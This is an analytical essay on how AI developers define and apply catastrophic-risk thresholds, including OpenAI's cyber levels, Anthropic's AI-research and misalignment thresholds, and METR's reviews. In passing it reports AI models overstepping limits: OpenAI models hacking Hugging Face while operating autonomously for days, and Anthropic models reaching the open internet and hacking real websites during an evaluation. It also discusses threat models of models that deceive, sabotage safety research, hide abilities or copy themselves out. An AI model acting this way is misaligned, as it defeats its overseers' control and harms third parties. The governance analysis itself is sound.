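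Some of the evidence suits this purpose well because it compares AI directly with a clear baseline. In one experiment, people clicked on 54% of messages from a largely automated AI system, about the same as for messages by human experts, and on 12% of ordinary phishing messages. The evidence on volume is weaker. An industry group counted 1,130,393 phishing attacks in the second quarter of 2025, about four times as many as in the same quarter of 2020. But ChatGPT didn't appear until late 2022, so the increase can't all be due to modern chatbots, and the count alone doesn't show how much they contributed.

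Phishing is also a modest harm by the standards of most frameworks. The FBI recorded a little over $70 million in reported losses from phishing and similar fraud in 2024, while OpenAI's definition of severe harm starts at hundreds of billions of dollars. The paper reasonably responds that developers concentrate too much on spectacular new attacks and may miss gradual changes in common ones. Phishing is also a frequent way into a computer network, so it can lead to much worse attacks. But to connect phishing to a catastrophe, the paper's network would need nodes for the later stages, where the data are thinner.

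The paper acknowledges other limits. Networks often reduce a complicated event to success or failure, which leaves out partial successes. Researchers have to keep revising the networks' structure as well as their numbers. Security companies may exaggerate threats in their reports to sell products. There is no record of past "intolerable" AI risks to check the results against.

The method's main advantage is that readers who disagree with the verdict can find the probability they dispute and argue about it. With a phrase like "sufficient uplift", they can't tell whether they disagree about the model, the attackers or the acceptable risk. But a network built mostly on opinions could give an answer that looks precise but is no better than those opinions, so developers would need to publish the inputs and show how much changing them affects the verdict.

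### How comparison with earlier models can hide rising risk

*Toward Risk Thresholds* also criticises developers for comparing each new model with earlier AI systems, because risk can then creep up and come to look like normal progress. It recommends comparing models with what people can do without AI. Suppose a company accepts any model that increases successful attacks by less than 10% compared with the previous one. Ten models in a row that each add 8% would all pass, but together they would more than double the number of successful attacks.

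The criticism applies more to some thresholds than to others. Amazon asks whether a model helps more than other publicly available tools, so its baseline moves as rivals improve. Google DeepMind defines its cyber level against a world without generative AI, which avoids the problem at that stage. But when it later decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, it may consider that similarly capable models with few protections are already public. OpenAI's High threshold refers to "existing" bottlenecks but gives no baseline year in that sentence, so it is unclear whether a bottleneck that last year's model already removed would still count.

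### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In December 2025, Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI was planning as though each new model could reach its High cyber level. Scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% for GPT-5 in August to 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and applied its High cyber safeguards for the first time. It did so as a precaution because it lacked "definitive evidence" that the model reached the level. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, however, called GPT-5.3-Codex the first model that "hits 'high'", according to Fortune (2026).

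The Midas Project, a watchdog group, then accused OpenAI of breaking California's AI safety law. It argued that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that OpenAI's own framework required at this level. Fortune describes these safeguards as protections against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

The argument was about how to read a table in the framework. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires protections against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment" of a model at the High cyber level, with no further condition. In the neighbouring risk column, OpenAI writes that hacking ability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy could undermine its control over all other risks. Long-range autonomy means carrying out a long series of actions without human direction, such as those needed to complete a serious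 cyberattack.

OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only to a model with both abilities, and that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy. It conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune, and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report released with the model.

The Midas Project's reading is closer to the text, because the column that lists the requirements has no autonomy condition. OpenAI's reading has some support, though, because that column's heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific", and the risk that best matches a misalignment safeguard is the one that mentions autonomy. Another table doesn't settle the matter, because under long-range autonomy OpenAI calls for a misalignment report if a model is High or Critical in any tracked category, which could mean every such model or only the autonomous ones.

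OpenAI's reading also makes compliance hard to verify, because the framework lists long-range autonomy as a research topic and sets no threshold for it. Outsiders had no agreed standard for checking whether GPT-5.3-Codex had that capability. OpenAI also published the clarification alongside the model it exempted, which couldn't reassure anyone who suspected the company of choosing the convenient interpretation.

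The dispute reopened in July, after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that the models worked independently for days. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, argued that they clearly had long-range autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. Nolan mentions no regulator's decision on the February complaint.

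OpenAI's practice has since moved towards what the Midas Project wanted. In August, OpenAI acknowledged that its monitoring had not covered every training run or other use of models with tools. It now requires monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face incident. This rule avoids the February dispute because it doesn't depend on a finding about autonomy, but it doesn't show who was right then, since Sol is a later model.

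### Thresholds that depend on use

The disputed safeguard depended partly on usage, because it applied to large-scale internal deployment. Anthropic's 2026 policy goes further and includes usage in the threshold itself. The relevant column is headed "Capability or usage threshold", and one entry concerns "misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings".

An AI system meets this threshold if people rely on it heavily, it has extensive access to sensitive assets, and it has a moderate ability to pursue goals on its own and conceal its actions. Together, these must make it plausible that the system could carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the first systems to meet the threshold to be those that major AI companies use extensively in their own work, since these could influence how the companies train later systems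 and judge their safety.

Suppose a company uses a model only to summarise customer emails. The model might be quite capable of sabotage, but it has access to little of importance. The company then lets the same model write training code, run safety tests and change important systems without a person's approval. The company could now be over the threshold, even though the model's abilities haven't changed. Withdrawing that access could bring the company back under, which wouldn't be possible if the threshold were based only on ability.

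Anthropic asks what the system could do "if directed toward this goal", whether deliberately or by accident, so a model can meet the definition without having bad intentions. The developer uses evidence that a model is unlikely to deceive or sabotage its users later, when arguing that the risk is under control. This order is sensible because tests of a model's intentions are hard to trust if the model may be able to recognise and manipulate them.

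Google DeepMind and OpenAI define their levels for AI systems that act against their operators by ability alone. At Google DeepMind, a model reaches the first level when it understands its situation and can avoid basic oversight well enough that the company "cannot rule out" the model significantly undermining human control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sorts models by how independently they work and how well they can avoid detection, and describes most of these levels as exploratory. Both companies can test for such abilities before they use a model. Google DeepMind considers how it uses a model internally only after the model reaches the first level, so a less capable model with a great deal of responsibility might never trigger that assessment.

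Anthropic's approach covers that case, but "highly relied on", "extensive access" and "moderate capacity" are as vague as "meaningful uplift". A company could make them more precise by measuring, for instance, how many sensitive systems a model can change without approval and what share of safety tests it helps to run. A pre-release ability test remains informative as long as the model stays the same, but these measurements would need regular updates because a manager can expand a model's access in an afternoon. Anthropic's Risk Reports come out only every three to six months.

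Crossing the threshold is harder to detect outside the company. Anthropic expects that the threshold may eventually apply to AI systems in government and other high-stakes settings. A customer in one of those settings could cross it by giving more work to a model it already has, and the developer might not know.

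## Why do people who see the same results disagree about whether a threshold was crossed?

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic reported that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not seem to have met the company's threshold for AI research. Anthropic meets this threshold, roughly, if AI could replace all of its research staff or is doubling the pace of AI progress. The next day, the company announced in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold. Outsiders also disagreed about whether it had, as did people at Anthropic and METR who had seen the confidential data.

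### February: a survey of sixteen people

By early 2026, Anthropic's models scored so high on its automated research tasks that the tasks could no longer show a model was below the threshold. In its February Risk Report, the company relied mainly on the survey in which 16 of its staff assessed Claude Opus 4.6. It also used internal research tests and internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* points out that much of this evidence was not public.

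Five of the sixteen Anthropic staff surveyed at first gave an answer other than "unlikely" when asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. The lowest option was "under 50%", so someone who saw a 45% chance would have ticked the same box as someone who saw a 1% chance. Even if all sixteen had ticked that box, the survey would have shown only that they thought replacement less likely than not, which is weaker than Anthropic's claim that the risk was very low.

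METR reviewed this part of the report in May. It agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing, and noted that its own earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a "no" and overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it.

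The missing response alone makes little difference. If sixteen randomly chosen employees all answer "no", up to 17% of their colleagues could still disagree, at 95% confidence, compared with 18% for fifteen employees. Overlooking partial acceleration was much more serious, because partial acceleration led Anthropic to announce a crossing nine months later.

METR accepted the conclusion of Anthropic's report because of evidence from outside the report. Its own evaluations suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported since the model's release that it had automated any of those fields. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report. Some of the outside evidence also comes too late to guide a release decision, because customers can't show whether a model automates a field until they have access to it.

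### August: "less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic's August Risk Report covered its models up to 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code added to Anthropic's production software. The company thought AI was making its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that the public version of the report described the acceleration its leading indicators pointed to as "less than a factor of 2".

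METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less sure. Its central estimate was just below 2, and Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). METR calculated that one of the leading indicators in the private version implied a 1.97-fold acceleration.

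"Less than a factor of 2" accurately describes both 1.97 and 1.2, but 1.2 would worry people much less. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its threshold by 15 July, while agreeing that the catastrophic risk from the models of that date was low.

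Most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic nevertheless leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then. The two organisations also roughly agreed on the estimate. They disagreed mostly about what Anthropic should tell people who couldn't see it.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was at first sceptical of Anthropic's Risk Reports, but in *Anthropic Risk Report* he credits the company with revealing a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it did not have to disclose.

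### How fast was Anthropic improving?

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the larger investigation that included METR's review, which looked at how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR didn't try out the unreleased models itself.

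Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This estimate covers only tasks where someone can state the goal clearly and grade the result. METR said it would not have been surprised by a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the evidence was Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which METR calls AECI. Scores on it had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed other choices, such as which models to include or how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

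When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Alternatively, it suggested, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, which could make comparisons with them misleading.

Even among Anthropic's own models, the conclusion depends on which ones people include. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at the public models could reasonably see a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos class, and no lasting change of pace. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models rule out that reading, and including them raised the estimate from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card to 1.9.

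In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, redrew METR's graph in several ways. A middle position, with a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the old pace, also matched the data quite well.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before |
|---|---|
| One indicator in Anthropic's private August report, as METR calculated it | 1.97 |
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
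| METR's alternative assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay's jump at Mythos plus a faster pace | 1.63 after the jump |

A single year of data can't separate the last account from METR's. dprkay puts the new trend at 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before. At 1.63 times the old pace, models would gain roughly 24.5 points in a year, and a one-off jump of 4.5 points would bring the total to the same 29. The accounts would diverge the following year, when, without another jump, models would gain 24.5 points on one account and 29 on the other. They also lead to different verdicts, since a speedup of 1.63 times is well short of a doubling and 1.9 times is close to one.

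### What Anthropic redacted

Benchmark scores were the part of the case that METR could publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where a redaction mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The material it couldn't share included the forecasts for future models and, according to Mowshowitz, the analysis of what might slow further progress.

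METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees the company's scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

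That is a serious argument for a company that fears a race. It also gives Anthropic reason to hide more of the relevant evidence as it gets closer to the danger its threshold describes, because the methods that speed up its research are the ones it least wants rivals to copy.

Outsiders disagree partly because they lack the data, but publishing all of it would not have ended the disagreement. METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Even with access to the data, METR's team was not unanimous about the pace, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

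### Three filings in fifteen days

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public during these months, so it also had to describe its progress to investors. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and amended it on 2 and 10 November. Zinner compares the wording of the three versions.

In October, Anthropic warned that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until afterwards. In an amendment on 2 November, it added that this had already happened. It also warned in the amendment that it "may imminently meet" the AI research threshold (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). At that point, the company still wrote that it had not designated any of its current models as exceeding the threshold.

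On 10 November, Anthropic dropped that sentence and announced that it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and on how fast it was progressing overall, not on observations of its current models. It was still assessing the data and their implications and promised further reports. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

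In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the research staff. This can be consistent with the filing, which concerns whether progress is doubling across a series of models, not whether one model could replace the staff. The policy allows Anthropic to answer the question about doubling based on what it expects to happen. Mythos 5.2 could therefore fall short while the company as a whole meets the threshold.

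There is good reason to let expectations count, because Anthropic writes in the filing that much of its evidence comes from lagging indicators. By the time a benchmark trend shows faster progress, the research behind it is already done, so a company that waited for a clear trend would respond late.

However, expectations are much harder to check than observations. Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when. The policy's phrase "observe or expect" also has no time limit. Under a literal reading, a company confident about AI could have met the threshold years ago by expecting a doubling sometime in the 2030s.

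The intended audience also affects how much evidence an announcement provides. In its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, Anthropic planned to sell shares worth at least $56 billion at its estimated price range. Companies selling shares have a legal reason to disclose risks generously, since investors can sue over an omitted risk, and a commercial reason to let investors think their technology is improving very fast. Both motives favour announcing a crossing, so an announcement in the filing is weaker evidence of acceleration than the same words in a Risk Report with supporting data.

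### Had Anthropic already crossed the threshold?

Four days before the announcement, Cotra used METR's report and Anthropic's policy to argue that Anthropic had probably already crossed the threshold. The argument relied on the policy's conditions on the pace of progress and its cause, because METR's best guess was that the pace had roughly doubled and that AI was responsible for most of the increase.

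This doesn't contradict the researchers who leaned against a crossing, because they were judging whether the threshold had been crossed by 15 July, while Cotra was writing in November about data up to October. The different dates explain some of the apparent disagreement.

Cotra's reading is natural, but it depends on details of the policy, such as how it defines the old pace. METR compared the past year with the average pace between March 2024 and October 2025, while Anthropic's definition refers to the *fastest* pace it had sustained before AI contributed much. METR noted that Anthropic may have been progressing relatively slowly before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger. If the average was 15 points a year but the fastest sustained pace was 17, then 29 points a year is 1.7 times the old pace, not 1.9.

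The policy also compares progress with what Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions, and this is harder to satisfy than it looks. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Set the old pace at 1. The new pace is 1.9, so the increase is 0.9, and the other 20% of it would have happened anyway:

pace without AI = 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 1.18

speed-up due to AI = 1.9 ÷ 1.18 ≈ 1.6

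On these numbers, AI makes progress only 1.6 times as fast as it would otherwise be, even though an 80% share sounds like ample proof that AI is the main cause. The overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one for AI's own contribution to be a doubling.

Cotra could reply that the pace without AI might have fallen, because the past year's faster progress has used up many of the easy ideas. If progress without AI would now be 0.9 times the old pace, AI is making it 2.1 times as fast. METR's 80% is a subjective guess, and nobody can observe Anthropic without AI, so the data can't show whether 1.6 or 2.1 is right.

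Finally, the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Cotra thinks the acceleration could compound very quickly, since better models would speed up the work on their successors. Mowshowitz reads METR's report as finding no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent this, but the supporting analysis is redacted.

The public evidence makes Cotra's conclusion plausible for October but does not establish it. The conclusion is stronger as a warning that Anthropic was at or near the threshold, which Anthropic's announcement four days later supports.

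### Did a training method cause the speed-up?

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers a rival explanation that doesn't involve AI doing research, in a comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The comment starts from an earlier acceleration in mid-to-late 2024, when the best scores on the public Epoch Capabilities Index began to rise about twice as fast. OpenAI introduced reasoning models around the same time. Developers train these models with large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model works through many problems and is rewarded for good answers.

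The scores of individual companies show that the 2024 acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their pace of improvement also roughly doubled, and the change is visible in the public index without any internal data. nostalgebraist points out that each company's pace doubled once, at a different time, so the frontier is not now moving at four times its original speed. Nobody attributed OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough to help much. Perhaps Anthropic's acceleration came from the same improvement in training, a year later.

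If that is right, Anthropic's observed progress had not crossed its threshold, however fast its models were improving, because gains from a better training method do not count as automation.

METR and Anthropic accept part of this. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused its speed-up in 2025, and METR thought such factors had probably played a large role late that year. But they disagree with nostalgebraist about why the faster pace has lasted. Anthropic believes its models have been a key factor in sustaining it, and METR's estimate of 80% is for October 2026, not the start of the acceleration.

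Their account makes sense if a new training method gives a burst of progress that then fades, with AI making up the difference. But OpenAI's pace stayed roughly constant after the 2024 change, which counts against this assumption. A training method can apparently support a doubled pace for some time without much help from AI agents. Both explanations predict a year of steady, faster progress at Anthropic.

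Interviews don't settle the matter either. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that AI had led them to try far more ideas. Another thought that hiring was probably the biggest factor, which wouldn't count under Anthropic's definition. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, but that doesn't rule out nostalgebraist's explanation, because a better training method can raise scores without it.

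The two causes may also overlap. If AI agents wrote many of the problems Anthropic trained its reasoning models on, the new method and the automation would both be responsible, and dividing the credit between them would be somewhat arbitrary.

METR saw evidence that nostalgebraist did not, and its staff had no obvious reason to exaggerate, so its judgement deserves considerable weight. But METR has published much weaker evidence for what caused Anthropic's progress to speed up than for the speed-up itself. A further speed-up would help show which explanation is right. If Anthropic's progress reached three or four times the old rate, and no new training method accounted for it, the increase would be too large to explain as a later repeat of OpenAI's doubling.

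### Which disagreements could better drafting have removed?

People in this case disagreed about what the threshold means, how to measure the pace of progress, what caused the acceleration, what will happen next and how much proof a verdict needs. Better drafting would have helped much more with some of these disagreements than with others.

Most of the disagreements about what the threshold meant were avoidable. Anthropic could have stated in the policy that the test of pace applies to the company, not to a single model, and then the filing and the system card would not have seemed to conflict. It could also have given the old pace as a figure on a stated index and said whether progress on well-specified tasks is enough. In July it had already removed one ambiguity by deciding that AI which only keeps progress at its usual rate doesn't count. Without that revision, critics could have argued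 in November that Anthropic had crossed the threshold long before.

**Standard of proof.** A policy can also state how sure the company must be, and this one left it open. As a rough calculation, METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 around an estimate of 1.9 implies about a 40% chance that the true figure on the index is above 2. Whether that counts as a crossing depends on the rule:

| Rule | Verdict |
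|---|---|
| Crossed if a doubling is more likely than not | Not crossed |
| Crossed unless the company is 95% sure that progress has not doubled | Crossed |
| Crossed only if the company is 95% sure that progress has doubled | Not crossed |

METR could call a crossing in July "plausible" while most researchers leaned against it because the two judgments follow different rules for when a threshold counts as crossed. The February dispute was also about which rule to use, since METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was very low but disagreed about whether Anthropic had shown it. Writing the rule down would have ended the argument about which one applies, but somebody would still have had to choose it by weighing the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed crossing.

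Clearer drafting could have removed about half of the disagreement about the forecast. The policy could require, for example, that Anthropic's median forecast show a doubled pace within the next six months, and that the company give an outside reviewer the forecast before announcing whether the threshold was crossed. Readers would then know what "expect" meant. They would still disagree about the future, and some recent forecasts were too low. According to Mowshowitz, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one either. A threshold that depended on their forecasts would not have been triggered, even though Anthropic's pace roughly doubled.

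Anthropic could have prevented disagreement over the measurement by specifying in advance which index to use, which models to include and from what date. Everyone would then have calculated the same number, with no chance to choose among these after seeing the graph, but the number could still have been wrong. METR's alternatives, which ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, mostly fit the data about equally well, so a rule that picked one of them would have hidden the uncertainty without reducing it. Results from more models over a longer period will reduce it, but only after the period when an early warning would be most useful.

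No wording could have settled whether AI or a training method was responsible for the faster progress, because the answer depends on how fast Anthropic would have progressed without AI. The company could have avoided the question by setting a threshold for pace alone, though it would then have crossed the threshold whenever a large purchase of chips or a new method doubled its pace, even if people had done all the research. That matters little to someone who mainly worries that society can't keep up, since fast progress leaves less time to prepare whatever its source. But someone worried about AI improving itself beyond human control needs to know whether AI caused the speedup, which a threshold for pace alone wouldn't measure.

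## Can a definition written in advance keep up with new threats?

A capability criterion can go out of date because models start to pass all its tests, because the threat model behind it proves wrong, or because a danger appears that the developer never listed. The developer can replace tests that models already pass without changing the threshold. But to correct the threat model or cover a new danger, it has to change what it promised. Critics are suspicious of such changes because a company could also rewrite a threshold that is merely inconvenient.

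### When models pass the tests

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon. It rates each task by how long a skilled person takes to do it, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and few were left that models couldn't do. METR had added more tasks in January, but its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that even the larger set had relatively few that the latest models failed.

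When a model fails almost nothing, its time horizon is mostly guesswork. Suppose that a model's odds of success halve whenever a task gets twice as long, and that the longest tasks in the set take 8 hours. Then

time horizon = 8 hours × (chance of success on the longest tasks ÷ chance of failure)

A model that completes 10 of 20 such tasks has an estimated horizon of 8 hours, with a range of about 3 to 21 hours after allowing for chance. A model that completes 19 of 20 has an estimated horizon of 152 hours, but the range is from 24 to more than 6,000 hours because the estimate depends on a single failure.

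Something similar happened with Claude Opus 4.6. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its time horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. If a developer had set a threshold at 40 hours, roughly a working week, this result could not have shown whether the model had crossed it. At METR's latest estimate of the pace, horizons take about 13 months to grow from 5.3 hours to 66, so the uncertainty about this one model was equal to about a year of progress.

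Small choices in the analysis also start to matter more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one statistical mistake lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and affected older models less. In November, ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. If those times were wrong by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, which makes the trend a better basis for a criterion than the level. However, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which might bias the trend too, and ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

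METR published a new set of tasks, including much longer ones, on 20 November 2026. The update's title fairly summarises the problem: *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months.

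Adding longer tasks extends the scale to more capable models, but calibrating those tasks takes a lot of human time. Having three people attempt each of fifty week-long tasks would take 150 working weeks, or about three years of one person's time. At the current pace, the models' time horizon would be ten times as long after the first year. METR therefore mostly estimated the human times instead of measuring them, which brings back some of the uncertainty that the longer tasks were supposed to remove.

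METR also added open-ended tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving on open-ended tasks too. A year earlier, METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" on evaluation design, and it now rates Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar".

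These tasks are far from saturated and much closer to a researcher's daily work, but there are only a few of them, and someone has to judge each answer. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". A developer that relied on them would give up precision to measure roughly the right thing. That is probably a good trade for a threshold about replacing researchers, but careful readers would be more likely to disagree about the result.

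Models' performance differs greatly between the two sorts of task. OpenAI reported in the same week that its models do worse on real work its employees give them than on METR's original tasks. Ramez Naam, an author and investor whose figures Faisal reports, used internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published to estimate the length of real tasks that models can complete 80% of the time. He got 9 minutes for Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes for OpenAI. Extrapolating from METR's chart gives figures 33 and 41 times higher, or about 5 and 11 hours. By these estimates, the models would be far past a threshold of "one hour at 80% reliability" on METR's tasks but well short of it on real work.

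### When the threat model proves wrong

In October 2024, Anthropic changed autonomous replication from a trigger for stronger safeguards to a checkpoint. It promised to speed up work on those safeguards if a model reached the checkpoint, but no longer promised to apply them automatically.

Anthropic explained briefly that the trigger had been a stopgap and was set too low. It was probably too low because the threat model left out a step between copying and harm. A model that can copy itself to another computer hasn't yet hurt anyone, and the original trigger did not depend on what the model would do next. In the same update, Anthropic added its first threshold for AI research, partly because it thought this ability might give early warning of automated research in other fields. The company now asked whether a model could speed up dangerous work, and focused less on whether it could survive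 alone.

Anthropic also replaced the placeholder tasks that its 2023 policy named for measuring autonomy before it updated the policy, during its last round of testing under it. Anthropic later conceded that its rules could be read as requiring a policy update first. It believed the new tests better measured the stated standard, which was software work that takes an expert two to eight hours.

A trigger set at that standard would probably have been met around late 2025, when Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours. Anthropic had by then been using third-level protections for six months because of biological risks, so the demotion seems to have delayed nothing, though Anthropic couldn't have known this in 2024.

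Replication has since come back as part of a different threat model. Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could do catastrophic damage, including by copying itself out of the company's systems and operating on its own. Mowshowitz is not convinced that Anthropic could reliably stop a future model from doing so.

The novel-weapons threshold changed in a more technical way. In March 2025, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. Since May 2026, it has covered models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits such work. A model meets the threshold if a well-resourced team could use it for everything, from design to deployment, that would otherwise require recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic said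 it reworded the threshold to "better track the threat model of concern".

This wording specifies more precisely who the attacker's team lacks, and it changes the comparison a tester should make. Suppose a team tries a harmless stand-in project with ten stages. The team completes two stages alone, five with the model, and nine with a leading specialist. The model would cross a threshold that required substantial help, since it more than doubles what the team can do, but it would not cross the current threshold because it has not substituted for the specialist.

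Mowshowitz thinks scarce expertise is a reasonable main scenario but worries about considering only that one. A model might, for instance, let a team of ordinary researchers work so fast that they can rely on trial and error, without ever matching a specialist's judgement. The new threshold doesn't cover that kind of help, an omission that matters only if experts are wrong that the shortage of specialists is the obstacle.

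### When nobody set a threshold for the danger

In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software, because the model's hacking ability had increased sharply. Anthropic's policy did not require this restriction. The policy's table of thresholds covers known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research, but not cyberattacks.

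Anthropic's 2024 and 2025 policies named cyber operations as an ability to investigate but set no threshold for them. The current policy covers only the most extreme harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and cyberattacks alone arguably fall short of that. Mowshowitz understands this argument but still finds it odd to leave cyberattacks out, since in practice a company has to deal with the danger anyway. Anthropic did so by holding the model back, which looks sensible. Epoch AI later found that the model's ability to exploit software flaws had jumped about seven months ahead of the trend, though it was less sure how much better the model was in practice at finding them.

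Without a threshold, however, outsiders could not have predicted the restriction or known what would end it. In June Anthropic made Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, generally available with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. Those safeguards may well have been good enough, but there was no published standard to compare them with. Because OpenAI had defined its Critical level in writing, people at least knew roughly what to expect when Astra reached it. By July, Anthropic had updated its policy three times since the restriction without adding a cyber threshold.

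The threats in the policy's table are the minimum that a Risk Report must cover, so a report can also assess dangers that aren't listed. Each report must explain how Anthropic chose which catastrophic risks to assess, so a reader who thinks hacking belongs on the list can at least read that reasoning and dispute it.

Even when a danger is listed, its definition can leave out some cases. All eight of Anthropic's routes to catastrophic damage involve a model that does harm on purpose, and the company explicitly excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes. Mowshowitz objects that much of the damage in the events leading up to OpenAI's Hugging Face incident was incidental, including damage to OpenAI's training process. At Anthropic, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times during one evaluation, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Anthropic noticed only in a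 large retrospective review that it began after the events at OpenAI.

Mowshowitz argues more broadly that having an answer to eight named scenarios provides little reassurance about a ninth. The developer knew the eight in advance and prepared for them, so its success with them is biased evidence of how it would handle one it hadn't foreseen. This seems right, and it applies to every framework with a list of scenarios, however long.

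### Who decides what goes on the list?

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked persuasion alongside hacking, weapons and autonomy, and set levels for how effectively a model could change people's minds. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in April 2025 because, it said, persuasion did not fit the framework's criteria for severe harm. The company said it would handle the problem through its rules on political use and its investigations of influence operations.

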